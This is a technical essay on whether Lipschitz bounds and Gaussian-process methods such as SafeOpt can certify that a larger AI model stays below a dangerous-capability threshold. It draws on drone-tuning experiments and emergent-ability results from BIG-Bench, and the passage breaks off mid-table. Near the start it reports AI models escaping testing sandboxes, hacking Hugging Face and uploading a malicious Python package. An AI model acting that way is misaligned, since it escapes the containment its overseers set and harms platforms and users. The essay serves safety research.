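# Do dangerous AI capabilities change smoothly enough for safety margins based on Lipschitz bounds or Gaussian processes?

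## How a limit on steepness can certify an untested system

Safe optimisation is a family of methods from machine learning and control engineering for tuning a machine by trial and error when some errors would be disastrous. The algorithm tries settings on the real machine one at a time, and it has to predict whether each one is safe before trying it. To do that, it needs an assumption that links untried settings to those already tried. A common assumption is that there is a limit to how fast the measured quantity can change as the setting changes. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz constant.

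AI developers have a similar problem when they have tested one model and plan a larger one. Before training the larger model, or at least before running it, they want to know whether it will have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. They could build the model and test it, but in 2026 testing proved risky too. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) recounts how AI models broke out of their testing sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software.

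*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, separates two dangers. State hazard comes from keeping a model in service at some level of capability and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model before anybody knows its properties and builds up with each gain in capability. A trustworthy Lipschitz constant would help with step hazard, because the developer could calculate an upper limit on the next model's capability before training it. Developers do make decisions at that point. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security before it trained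 another generation.

### The rule

The capability curve is the graph of f(x), a model's measured ability at some task as a function of an input x, such as training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). The danger threshold h is the level of ability above which the developer treats a system as unsafe to build or run without further protection. The safety margin is the gap between the last measured ability and h. Companies already use the idea of a safety margin loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which a developer may test more often if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate.

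A function has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between them. On a graph, no straight line joining two points of the curve is steeper than L. A developer who knows L and has measured f(x) can certify an untested input x′ whenever

f(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ h.

Ability at x′ cannot exceed ability at x by more than L·d(x, x′), so if the measured ability at x plus L·d(x, x′) is at or below the threshold, ability at x′ is too. The inputs that meet this condition make up the safe set.

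In the technical literature, the inequality is usually reversed. SafeOpt, the algorithm that most of this work builds on, deals with quantities that are dangerous when too low, such as a robot's performance or a patient's comfort. It therefore subtracts L·d(x, x′) and requires the result to stay above h. Dangerous capability is a problem when it is high, so here we add the allowance instead.

Noisy measurements need only a small change. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, prove that a limit L on steepness and a limit E on measurement error are enough for safety. In the version for capabilities, the developer replaces f(x) with the measured score plus E, the worst that the true value could be, and the argument goes through as before. As long as both limits hold, the guarantee is certain. (SafeOpt itself works with a Gaussian process, a probability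 distribution over functions, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.)

Repeating the calculation after each test is called safe-set expansion. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) uses this kind of procedure to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The algorithm starts from settings that the engineer knows to be safe, tests one inside the current safe set, and uses the result to certify settings further out. It can only reach settings connected to the starting point by a chain of certified steps. For an AI developer, the starting point is the model that has already passed its tests.

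### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of hacking skill, the developer has set the danger threshold at 50%, and somebody has established that the score can rise by at most 15 points each time training compute doubles. The margin is 30 points, which two doublings could use up, so the developer may train a model with up to four times the compute. If measurement error could make the score three points too low, the margin shrinks to 27 points and the limit falls to 1.8 doublings, or about 3.5 times the compute.

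Now the developer trains the fourfold model, and it scores 35%. The curve has risen at half the permitted rate. The assumption still permits 15 points per doubling, though, so the remaining 15 points of margin pay for one more doubling and no more. If the curve keeps rising at 7.5 points per doubling and the developer always takes the largest certified step, the steps halve each time (leaving measurement error aside):

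| Compute, relative to the first model | Score | Margin left | Further doublings certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 30 points | 2 |
| 4× | 35% | 15 points | 1 |
| 8× | 42.5% | 7.5 points | 0.5 |
| 11.3× | 46.25% | 3.75 points | 0.25 |

The developer creeps towards sixteen times the original compute, where the true curve meets the threshold, and never passes it.

If L is valid and the measurements are exact, the largest tested model always gives a ceiling at least as tight as any smaller model does. A long record of safe small models therefore doesn't directly enlarge the safe set, and is useful only as evidence about L.

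The certification depends on the assumed limit, L. Suppose the true curve rises 40 points in the first doubling. The twofold model then scores 60%, although the rule gave it a ceiling of 35%, and the developer learns this only after building it. With a limit of 40 points per doubling, the 30-point margin would have covered three quarters of a doubling, or about 1.7 times the compute, and the twofold model would have stayed outside the safe set. If the rise comes one doubling later, the twofold model might score 25%, well within the assumed limit. The developer becomes more confident and builds the fourfold model, which scores 65%.

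### Discontinuous, steep or unforeseeable

Arguments about whether AI abilities "jump" tend to mix three worries: that the capability curve is discontinuous, that it is steep, and that nobody can predict how steep it will be. Discontinuity itself hardly matters for safety.

A curve that jumps at a single point has no Lipschitz constant, because no finite slope accounts for a rise over zero distance. But no experiment could reveal the jump. Two models with different amounts of compute are always some distance apart, so a developer can calculate the slope between every pair of measurements, take the largest, and draw a continuous curve through all the points that is never steeper than that. *Lipschitz constants in experimental optimization* (2016) describes a version of this check, which compares a guessed constant with every pair of results and always ends with a constant that fits the data.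 The paper adds that, in general, nobody can prove such a constant valid for an experimental function.

A continuous score can still rise too steeply for a safety margin to be of much use. A score that climbs 40 points over a hundredth of a doubling in compute has a Lipschitz constant of 4,000 points per doubling. With a 30-point margin, that constant certifies an increase in compute of only about half a percent. One such stretch sets the constant for the whole curve. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. The paper proposes average slope as a better measure of how hard a function is to learn. It may well be, but an average does not limit the slope where the curve crosses the threshold.

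A developer can scale safely along a steep curve if it knows a limit on the steepness and can move slowly. For example, if the score can rise by at most 60 points per doubling of compute, a 30-point margin allows 41% more compute at a time, though steps this small are tedious and expensive. Without a known limit, the developer can't certify a step of any size, even if the curve is gentle.

Engineers get the limit on steepness from prior knowledge of the physics and from high-fidelity simulation, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025). *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies the Lipschitz-only method to a safety-critical problem in vehicles. For a car, an engineer can base the calculation on its mass and the force its brakes can exert, but nobody has equations of that kind for a language model's skill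 at hacking.

The alternative is to estimate L from measurements. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the range of inputs, measurements that leave part of the range unsampled can support only a lower confidence bound, meaning that the true constant is probably at least that large. A safety case needs an upper bound. Keslin proves that the lower bound converges to the true constant as samples accumulate, and suggests that a generous confidence level could make it serve, "in some sense", as an upper bound. But the proof assumes samples drawn at random from the entire range, while an AI developer can sample only models at or below the current frontier and needs a bound that holds beyond it.

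Other estimators have the same problem. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) notes that one such rule never gives an upper bound on the true constant from finite samples. Fiedler and colleagues raise the more basic objection that estimating L requires trying inputs, and those trials must already be safe. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, listed how to estimate an unknown Lipschitz constant as a question for future research.

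### What counts as distance

For AI, x can be training compute, when comparing different models, or training steps (the successive small updates to a model's internal numbers), when comparing earlier and later states of the same model. It can also be elicitation effort, the work of drawing out what a trained model can do through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a little extra training) or more computation per task. Each input has its own curve and its own L, and a limit on one curve's steepness implies nothing about the others.

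Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that their results carry over to other measures of distance, so a developer can also choose to count in doublings, with d(x, x′) = |log₂(x′/x)|. Doublings suit the industry because its training compute has grown roughly exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is one doubling every 5.2 months, and a total increase of about 10,000 times.

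If a score rises by c points with every doubling of compute, its slope per unit of raw compute is c/(x ln 2), where x is the amount of compute. That slope is 10,000 times steeper at the start of that period than at the end. A Lipschitz constant on the raw scale would have to cover the steepest stretch, among the smallest models, and would then allow almost no growth in compute at the frontier. On the logarithmic scale, the constant is c everywhere, but large steps look small. Two doublings mean four times the compute, and on Epoch AI's trend, frontier compute grows that much in a little over ten months.

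Training compute is also an imperfect axis for a steepness limit, because ability can rise as compute falls. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the phase after pretraining, where new techniques for teaching models to reason could reduce the pretraining compute needed for the same performance by roughly nine tenths.

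Researchers handle this with effective compute, which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms and data. The adjustment works well in hindsight, but a developer has to guess how much a technique not yet used at full scale will add. The distance to the next model is then uncertain, as well as the slope. Even the raw figure is hard to determine. Epoch AI, for example, asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training data.

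### Models come one at a time

The shrinking steps in the table are possible only if a developer can train a model with exactly 1.4 times the compute of the last one. In practice, large models are major investments, and developers make few of them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI historically multiplied training compute by around 100 with each whole-number generation of GPT, except GPT-5. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so at 15 points per doubling the allowance is almost 100 points, the entire scale of a percentage test. To certify a hundredfold increase in compute from a score of 20% with a threshold of 50%, the developer would have to know that the score rises by no more than 4.5 points per doubling.

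Scores on real hacking tests show how much margin a single new model can use up. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous frontier model for such work, scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, a similar test, the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. The same step between models used up 21.5 points of margin on one test and 12.1 on the other, so a Lipschitz constant from one test cannot simply be applied to another. The ability may also have risen further than ExploitBench can measure, since 100% is the maximum score.

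A developer can partly avoid this problem by saving snapshots of a large model as it trains and testing each one, which replaces one large step with many small ones. This works only if the developer tests often enough and is ready to stop the run, and post-training can still add abilities that no earlier snapshot showed. The developer can also easily increase elicitation effort in small steps in the laboratory, by raising the model's computation budget a little at a time. After release, however, users decide how much computation to use and which tools to attach, and they may immediately exceed the level of effort that the developer certified.

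## SafeOpt: safety bounds from Gaussian processes

The Lipschitz rule gives an upper bound on the value at an untested input but no best guess of that value, and a long record of tests on smaller models does not lower the bound. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that learns from all the measurements together, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured patients, where a bad setting can cause pain.

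If the method carried over to AI, a smooth record of test scores would justify larger steps in training compute. But the user has to supply several numbers in advance, including the length scale, which is especially easy to get wrong when scores have been flat so far.

### The statistical model

The user first describes what kind of function to expect. A Gaussian process does this by treating the function's values at any set of inputs as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

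k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the prior standard deviation (how far the function typically strays from its average, before any measurement) and ℓ is the length scale. Values half a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.88. At one length scale the correlation is 0.61, and at three it is only 0.01. With a long length scale, the function changes slowly and one test is informative about inputs far away.

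Measurements turn this prior into a prediction. If the prior average is zero and y is the list of scores so far, the predicted value and its variance at an untested input x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x).

K is the matrix of covariances between the tested inputs, k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each tested input, v is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. So μ(x) is a weighted sum of the scores.

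The second formula doesn't include the scores. The uncertainty σ(x) depends on the kernel and on where the user has tested, so a surprising score widens the interval only if the user responds by changing the kernel or its parameters.

### The procedure

SafeOpt looks for the highest value of f while never testing a setting where f is below the threshold h. It works in a loop:

1. The user supplies a seed set of settings that are already known to be safe.
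2. The algorithm fits the Gaussian process to all measurements so far and calculates the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for each setting. It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so an interval can shrink but never grow. Call the ends l(x) and u(x).
3. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, which is the Lipschitz rule with l(x) in place of an exact measurement.
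4. Within the safe set, it marks two kinds of candidate. Maximisers are settings that might still turn out to be the best, because u(x) is at least as high as the largest l anywhere in the set. Expanders are settings where a result as good as u(x) would certify at least one new setting.
5. It tests the candidate with the widest interval, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

For dangerous capabilities, the signs are reversed again, so the developer needs the upper end of the interval to stay at or below h. The developer also isn't trying to maximise the dangerous capability, so maximisers would have to come from a second function that measures usefulness. Later versions of SafeOpt allow separate functions for performance and safety.

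### What the theorem promises

The safety of the whole procedure rests on one inequality:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every input x and every round of testing.

SafeOpt's users need a β large enough to make this true with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate they are willing to accept. Fiedler and colleagues give the version that most later analyses use:

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

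R describes the size of the noise, and γ measures how much the user could have learned from the tests before this round. B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, a measure of how complex f is relative to the chosen kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that the kernel can build.)

The norm is easiest to understand for a function made of a few bumps, each with the shape of the kernel:

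f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …

The squared norm of a sum of bumps aᵢk(xᵢ, ·) is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of bumps. With s = 1, a function whose norm is at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, where ℓ is the length scale. A function that rises by 1 over a tenth of a length scale therefore has a norm of at least 10, while a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. The user of a Gaussian process still has to assume a limit on steepness, stated as a norm bound and a length scale.

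The theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes a finite set of possible settings, a seed set that is safe, a valid Lipschitz constant, a valid norm bound for the chosen kernel, and noise with zero mean and a known bound. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that SafeOpt tests is safe. After enough tests, it also finds a setting whose value is within any chosen ε of the best it could have reached safely.

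The probability in the theorem comes only from the measurement noise, since f is a fixed function, so a 99% guarantee does not mean that the method is safe for 99% of functions. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, note that without noise β reduces to B and the guarantee becomes certain. The risk that a capability curve is steeper than expected then depends entirely on whether the assumed norm bound, kernel and L are correct.

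### Tuning a drone

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two numbers in the position controller of a commercial quadrotor, which had to move one metre sideways in each five-second trial. They deliberately included some combinations that were certain to cause a crash in the grid of 10,000. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with a combination that made the drone unstable, because the model was least certain there. The modified SafeOpt started from a poor but stable controller and found a much better one in 30 trials, without testing any setting below the safety threshold.

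The researchers dropped the Lipschitz constant from the algorithm because they regarded it as one more number to tune. Instead, they certified a setting as safe whenever μ − βσ was above the threshold. They also simply set β to 2.

The researchers knew the machine and expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in either controller parameter to make a large difference, so they set the length scale ℓ to 0.05 in a search area 0.7 wide. They advise users who are in doubt to choose a short length scale and a large prior standard deviation, even though the search will then need more experiments. This advice is sensible, but following it requires some idea of what counts as short. People who build flight controllers have that idea, and thirty safe trials on one drone show that it was good enough in that case.

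*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) also calls the Lipschitz constant difficult to tune, and it certifies settings as safe using the Gaussian process alone. Its safety proof then depends on the norm bound B.

### What happens when β is a guess

Fiedler and colleagues found that, as far as they knew, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. The substitution is understandable, because the original formula gives very wide intervals. In the notation of Sui and colleagues, the half-width is √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)) standard deviations, where t is the round and B bounds the squared norm. With γ = 1 and a 1% failure rate (δ = 0.01), the half-width is already about 170 standard deviations in the first round, and an algorithm with intervals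 that wide would never certify anything new as safe.

SafeOpt needs its confidence intervals to hold at all inputs at once, in every round. A β of 2 gives a 95% interval for one input at a time, and only if the Gaussian process is the right model.

To test how often the β = 2 band fails to contain the true function, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points and fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the correct kernel and length scale. On average, the true function left the band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across the results was 39 percentage points, so the failure rate must have varied greatly between functions.

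They then ran the algorithms 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set each function's safety threshold a little below its average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. The last column of the table shows how far the value at the final choice had risen from the threshold towards the function's true maximum.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
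|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only algorithm | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm bound and a valid β, SafeOpt never violated the threshold. With a norm bound a quarter of the true value, it exceeded the 1% limit by a wide margin on the worst function. Overestimating the norm was safe, but with a bound twice the true value, more than two thirds of runs never started exploring. A cautious user therefore can't just pick a huge bound, and Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody has a good sense of what counts as huge.

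A review of the known mathematical descriptions of the norm found none that would let an engineer turn practical knowledge into an upper bound. Some can be calculated from a function's values, but these give lower bounds.

A wrong length scale can also cause failures. Fiedler and colleagues observed safety violations even with the correct norm when the model's length scale was four times the true one. Their reported violation rates conflict, because the rate across all runs (12.57%) is higher than the rate on the worst function (943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%). A length scale one-fifth of the true one reduced performance.

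Fiedler and colleagues propose the Lipschitz-only algorithm in the last row. It certifies settings as safe using the Lipschitz rule, with its allowance for noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to test next. If the Gaussian process is wrong, the search may be slow, but it stays safe, so the user can set β freely. There is no proof that the algorithm will always explore well. They suspect it would explore some strange functions poorly, though they found none in their experiments.

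The proof also works with a looser assumption than a fixed limit on slope. The user only needs a known limit φ(d) on how much the function can change over a distance d, where φ is continuous and increasing and φ(0) = 0. This could be more realistic for AI. A developer might be unable to rule out a sudden rise of 10 points, but have grounds to think that no sudden rise is larger. With a 30-point margin, the developer could reserve 10 points for a sudden rise and 20 for gradual growth.

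The algorithm achieved the zero in the table with a Lipschitz constant calculated from the functions it was tested on. The experimenters had made these functions themselves, so they could evaluate each one on a fine grid, take the steepest slope and add 10%.

### Why measurements cannot supply the limit

Measurements alone give only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant, because a steeper curve can always fit them. Any curve that fits a finite set of test results will still fit them exactly as well with a narrow spike added between two neighbouring inputs, or a sudden rise added beyond the last one, and the spike or rise can be arbitrarily steep.

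Keslin's confidence bound is one-sided for the same reason. The method rejects a constant only if every function that the constant permits fits the data badly, and a larger constant permits more functions. Even a good estimate can be hard to get if the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point, which *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) describes as the worst case. A good estimate then needs two samples close to that point, one on either side. If a capability curve steepens just above the frontier, the second sample would be the model that the developer is deciding whether to build.

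If we also assume that the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, we can put an upper bound on it. When samples are Δ apart, the slope anywhere between two adjacent samples is at most the average slope between them plus MΔ. This bound works well between samples, but beyond the last one, the maximum slope it allows grows by M per unit of distance. The developer also has to justify M instead of L.

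### How flat scores mislead the model

A small example shows how much depends on the length scale. Suppose a developer has tested one model and measures ability on a scale where that model scores 0 and the danger threshold is 1. The measurement is free of noise, the prior standard deviation is 1, the kernel is squared-exponential and β is 2 (so the developer is assuming a norm of at most 2). The prediction is then 0 for every larger model, and the uncertainty at distance d is

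σ(d) = √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

The developer may train a larger model as long as 2σ(d) ≤ 1. This requires exp(−d²/ℓ²) ≥ 3/4, or d ≤ ℓ√(ln(4/3)), which is about 0.54 length scales. The simple Lipschitz rule with L = B/ℓ = 2/ℓ allows a step of 0.5 length scales, nearly as far.

The size of the certified step depends on the length scale ℓ. If earlier scores barely changed across several orders of magnitude of compute, the developer might choose a length scale of three orders of magnitude. The certified step is then 1.6 orders of magnitude, a 41-fold increase in compute. If the true length scale is only half an order of magnitude, the justified step is 0.27 orders, or about 1.9-fold. Reaching the same 41-fold increase would then take six steps, with a test after each one.

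The new model uses 41 times the compute and is more than three true length scales away from the tested one, so the old measurement gives almost no information about it. The correct interval runs from −2 to 2, and its upper end is twice the threshold. If the capability curve were a random draw from the Gaussian process with the shorter length scale, the new model would have a 16% chance of exceeding the threshold.

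A larger β doesn't solve the problem. A bell-shaped bump half an order of magnitude wide has an infinite norm under a kernel whose length scale is three orders of magnitude, so no finite β covers it. Fiedler and colleagues warn that a function can lie outside the space defined by the chosen length scale even when the kernel comes from the right family.

Nor is a length scale of three orders a careless choice. It is what standard software would tend to produce. Users usually fit the length scale by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. Consider two noise-free scores, both equal to c, from models whose abilities have correlation ρ. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

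−c²/(1 + ρ) − ½ ln(1 − ρ²).

As the length scale grows, ρ approaches 1. The first term approaches −c²/2 while the second rises without limit, so fitting always favors a longer length scale. The fitted length scale stays finite only if the scores differ. With scores of 0 and c, for example, the first term would be −c²/(2(1 − ρ²)), which falls fast enough to outweigh the rise in the second.

Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that whenever noise-free data differ from the prior average by a constant, the fitted length scale is infinite and the model's predicted uncertainty is zero everywhere. They recommend that software check for such data and either warn the user or stop with an error. Allowing for noise keeps the fitted length scale finite, but flat data still do not rule out a very long one.

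Additional flat scores increase the certified distance even when the length scale is fixed. Suppose the developer in the example has also tested a smaller model, half a length scale below the first, and it scored 0 too. The certified distance rises from 0.54 to 0.77 length scales. With a length scale of three orders of magnitude, the permitted step grows from 41-fold to about 200-fold. Under the plain Lipschitz rule, the smaller model's score would not have increased the permitted step.

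Both effects come from the assumption of stationarity. In a stationary kernel, the covariance depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the function is assumed to be equally variable everywhere. Flat scores among small models then count as evidence that scores are flat among large ones. If an ability stays near zero until a model is big enough and then rises quickly, the early scores cover only the flat part, but adding more of them still reduces the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the rest.

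In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) define irreducible uncertainty as the variance left at an input after the user has learned everything about the function inside the region open to testing. They note that it is typically greater than zero outside that region. For a developer, the region is every model up to the current frontier. But the calculated variance depends on the kernel, and an overly smooth kernel makes it too small. The squared-exponential kernel is an extreme case. It generates functions so smooth that exact knowledge of one short stretch determines the whole curve, so it rules out a curve that is perfectly flat for a stretch and then rises.

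The prior standard deviation also matters. In the example, the interval never extends above 2. A developer with a threshold of 2 or more could certify models of any size without testing them, because the prior already rules out dangerous ability.

### Three repairs and what they assume

One option is a kernel that allows the function to behave differently in different places. A change-point kernel combines two ordinary kernels, k₁ for inputs before some point and k₂ for inputs after it:

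k(x, x′) = w(x)w(x′)k₁(x, x′) + (1 − w(x))(1 − w(x′))k₂(x, x′),

where the weight w falls from 1 to 0 around the change point. The user can estimate both kernels if there are data on both sides. A developer whose models all lie before the change has no data about k₂ or about where the change will come. The answer then depends entirely on where the developer puts it. In the example, a sharp change placed immediately above the tested model would raise the upper end of the interval to 2 at once, and the developer could certify nothing.

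Other non-stationary kernels let the length scale vary gradually with x. If the developer sets it to half an order of magnitude around and above the frontier, flat scores from small models can no longer lengthen it there, and the certified step in the example stays near 1.9-fold. That step is safe if half an order of magnitude is short enough, but the developer has to get the length scale from a source other than the scores.

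The length scale could be estimated from related tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to learn the statistical model from data on similar optimisation problems, and point out that it has no formal safety guarantee. For AI, a developer could collect the curves of many abilities that have already emerged and use the shortest length scale among them. If the new ability were like a random draw from the same collection as n earlier ones, the chance that it would be the steepest would be 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 earlier curves. This assumption may not hold, because developers have complete curves mainly for abilities that present models already have, and a dangerous ability that has not yet appeared may not resemble them.

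Zhang and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust a model's stated uncertainty according to its past errors. Their algorithm requires no norm bound, Lipschitz constant or correct kernel. However, it guarantees only that the share of unsafe trials will stay below a chosen rate α, not that every trial will be safe.

It does this by keeping a running score of excess violations. After each trial the algorithm updates it:

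new excess = old excess + η(e − α′),

where e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the speed of adjustment, and α′ is an internal target slightly stricter than α. The algorithm then chooses β from the excess, so violations widen the intervals and safe trials narrow them. If the excess reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the safe set shrinks to the original seed set, where trials are safe by assumption. The excess then falls until the algorithm can explore again. This works for any function when the safety measurements are exact. With noisy measurements, a second version keeps the violation rate below α with a chosen probability.

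The method suits problems with many trials and tolerable failures, such as the paper's example of searching for a drug with few side effects. It assumes that the user can detect a violation after each trial and then return to a safe setting. It also counts all violations equally, however severe. A developer who plans ten models and accepts a violation rate of 10% has agreed to one dangerous model. If the accepted rate is any lower, a developer who makes no assumptions about the curve can be sure of staying within it only by building nothing outside the original safe set.

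## BIG-Bench: sudden gains and the argument that the metric creates them

Before the next test, SafeOpt and the Lipschitz rule both need a limit on how steeply an ability can change. In 2022, two groups of researchers published evidence that AI abilities might not have a useful limit. They described language models that failed almost completely at a task across a wide range of sizes and then did it well at a larger size. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

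If the metric creates the sudden gains, the same family of models can have a steep capability curve under one scoring rule and a gentle curve under another. A developer then has to decide which curve to use to bound the danger.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its average prediction error, called the pretraining loss, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that individual abilities can improve abruptly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

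They found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of correct programs barely changed as model size grew roughly a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

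Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. Their own examples were harmless, but they saw a problem for safety assurance because a dangerous ability could be missing from every small model a developer tests and then appear in a large one.

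*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

The compute figures show that the Lipschitz rule would have set far too low a ceiling on GPT-3's addition score. The 13-billion-parameter model took 1.9 times the compute of the next smaller one. Even if the smaller model had scored zero, the steepest slope up to that point was at most about 8.5 percentage points per doubling of compute. The largest model took another 3.8 doublings. A developer who used 8.5 points as the Lipschitz constant would have calculated a ceiling of 40% for it, half its actual score.

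Experts have also misread flat scores. GPT-3 did no better than chance at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with about eight times the compute and neither of the suggested changes.

An ability also has no fixed scale at which it appears. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much training compute as GPT-3 before their arithmetic improved sharply. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason.

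### How BIG-Bench scored a breakthrough

Those 14 tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of them by hand. They listed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because the scores were too noisy. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent.

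One of the 45 flat tasks was a Python programming challenge. Language models have since become good programmers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a score of 93.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a different coding test.

BIG-Bench's own authors had proposed two numbers to describe a scaling curve, linearity and breakthroughness. A task has high breakthroughness if most of its gain comes at one point. Schaeffer and colleagues reuse the formula under the name "emergence score":

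breakthroughness = s · (max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the scores of successively larger models, and s is +1 if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score does, and −1 otherwise. The formula divides the total rise by the size of a typical step. A curve that rises in five equal steps gets a 5, while one that rises by 0.1 points four times and then by 50 points gets 504.

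This measure is useful for sorting curves afterward, but it isn't a slope, because the formula uses the order of the models and ignores how far apart they are in compute. A 50-point gain counts the same whether compute doubled or grew a hundredfold. The measure also gives no warning, because its value becomes large only after a model has made the jump.

According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench paper had already noted that the abrupt leaps disappeared under smoother metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into a theory with testable predictions.

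### Why all-or-nothing marking makes a curve steep

Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is k tokens long and the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of credit is

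p × p × … × p = pᵏ.

The slope of this with respect to p is k·pᵏ⁻¹. For a task with ten steps:

| Success per step, p | Expected number of wrong steps | Whole task right, p¹⁰ | Slope, 10p⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
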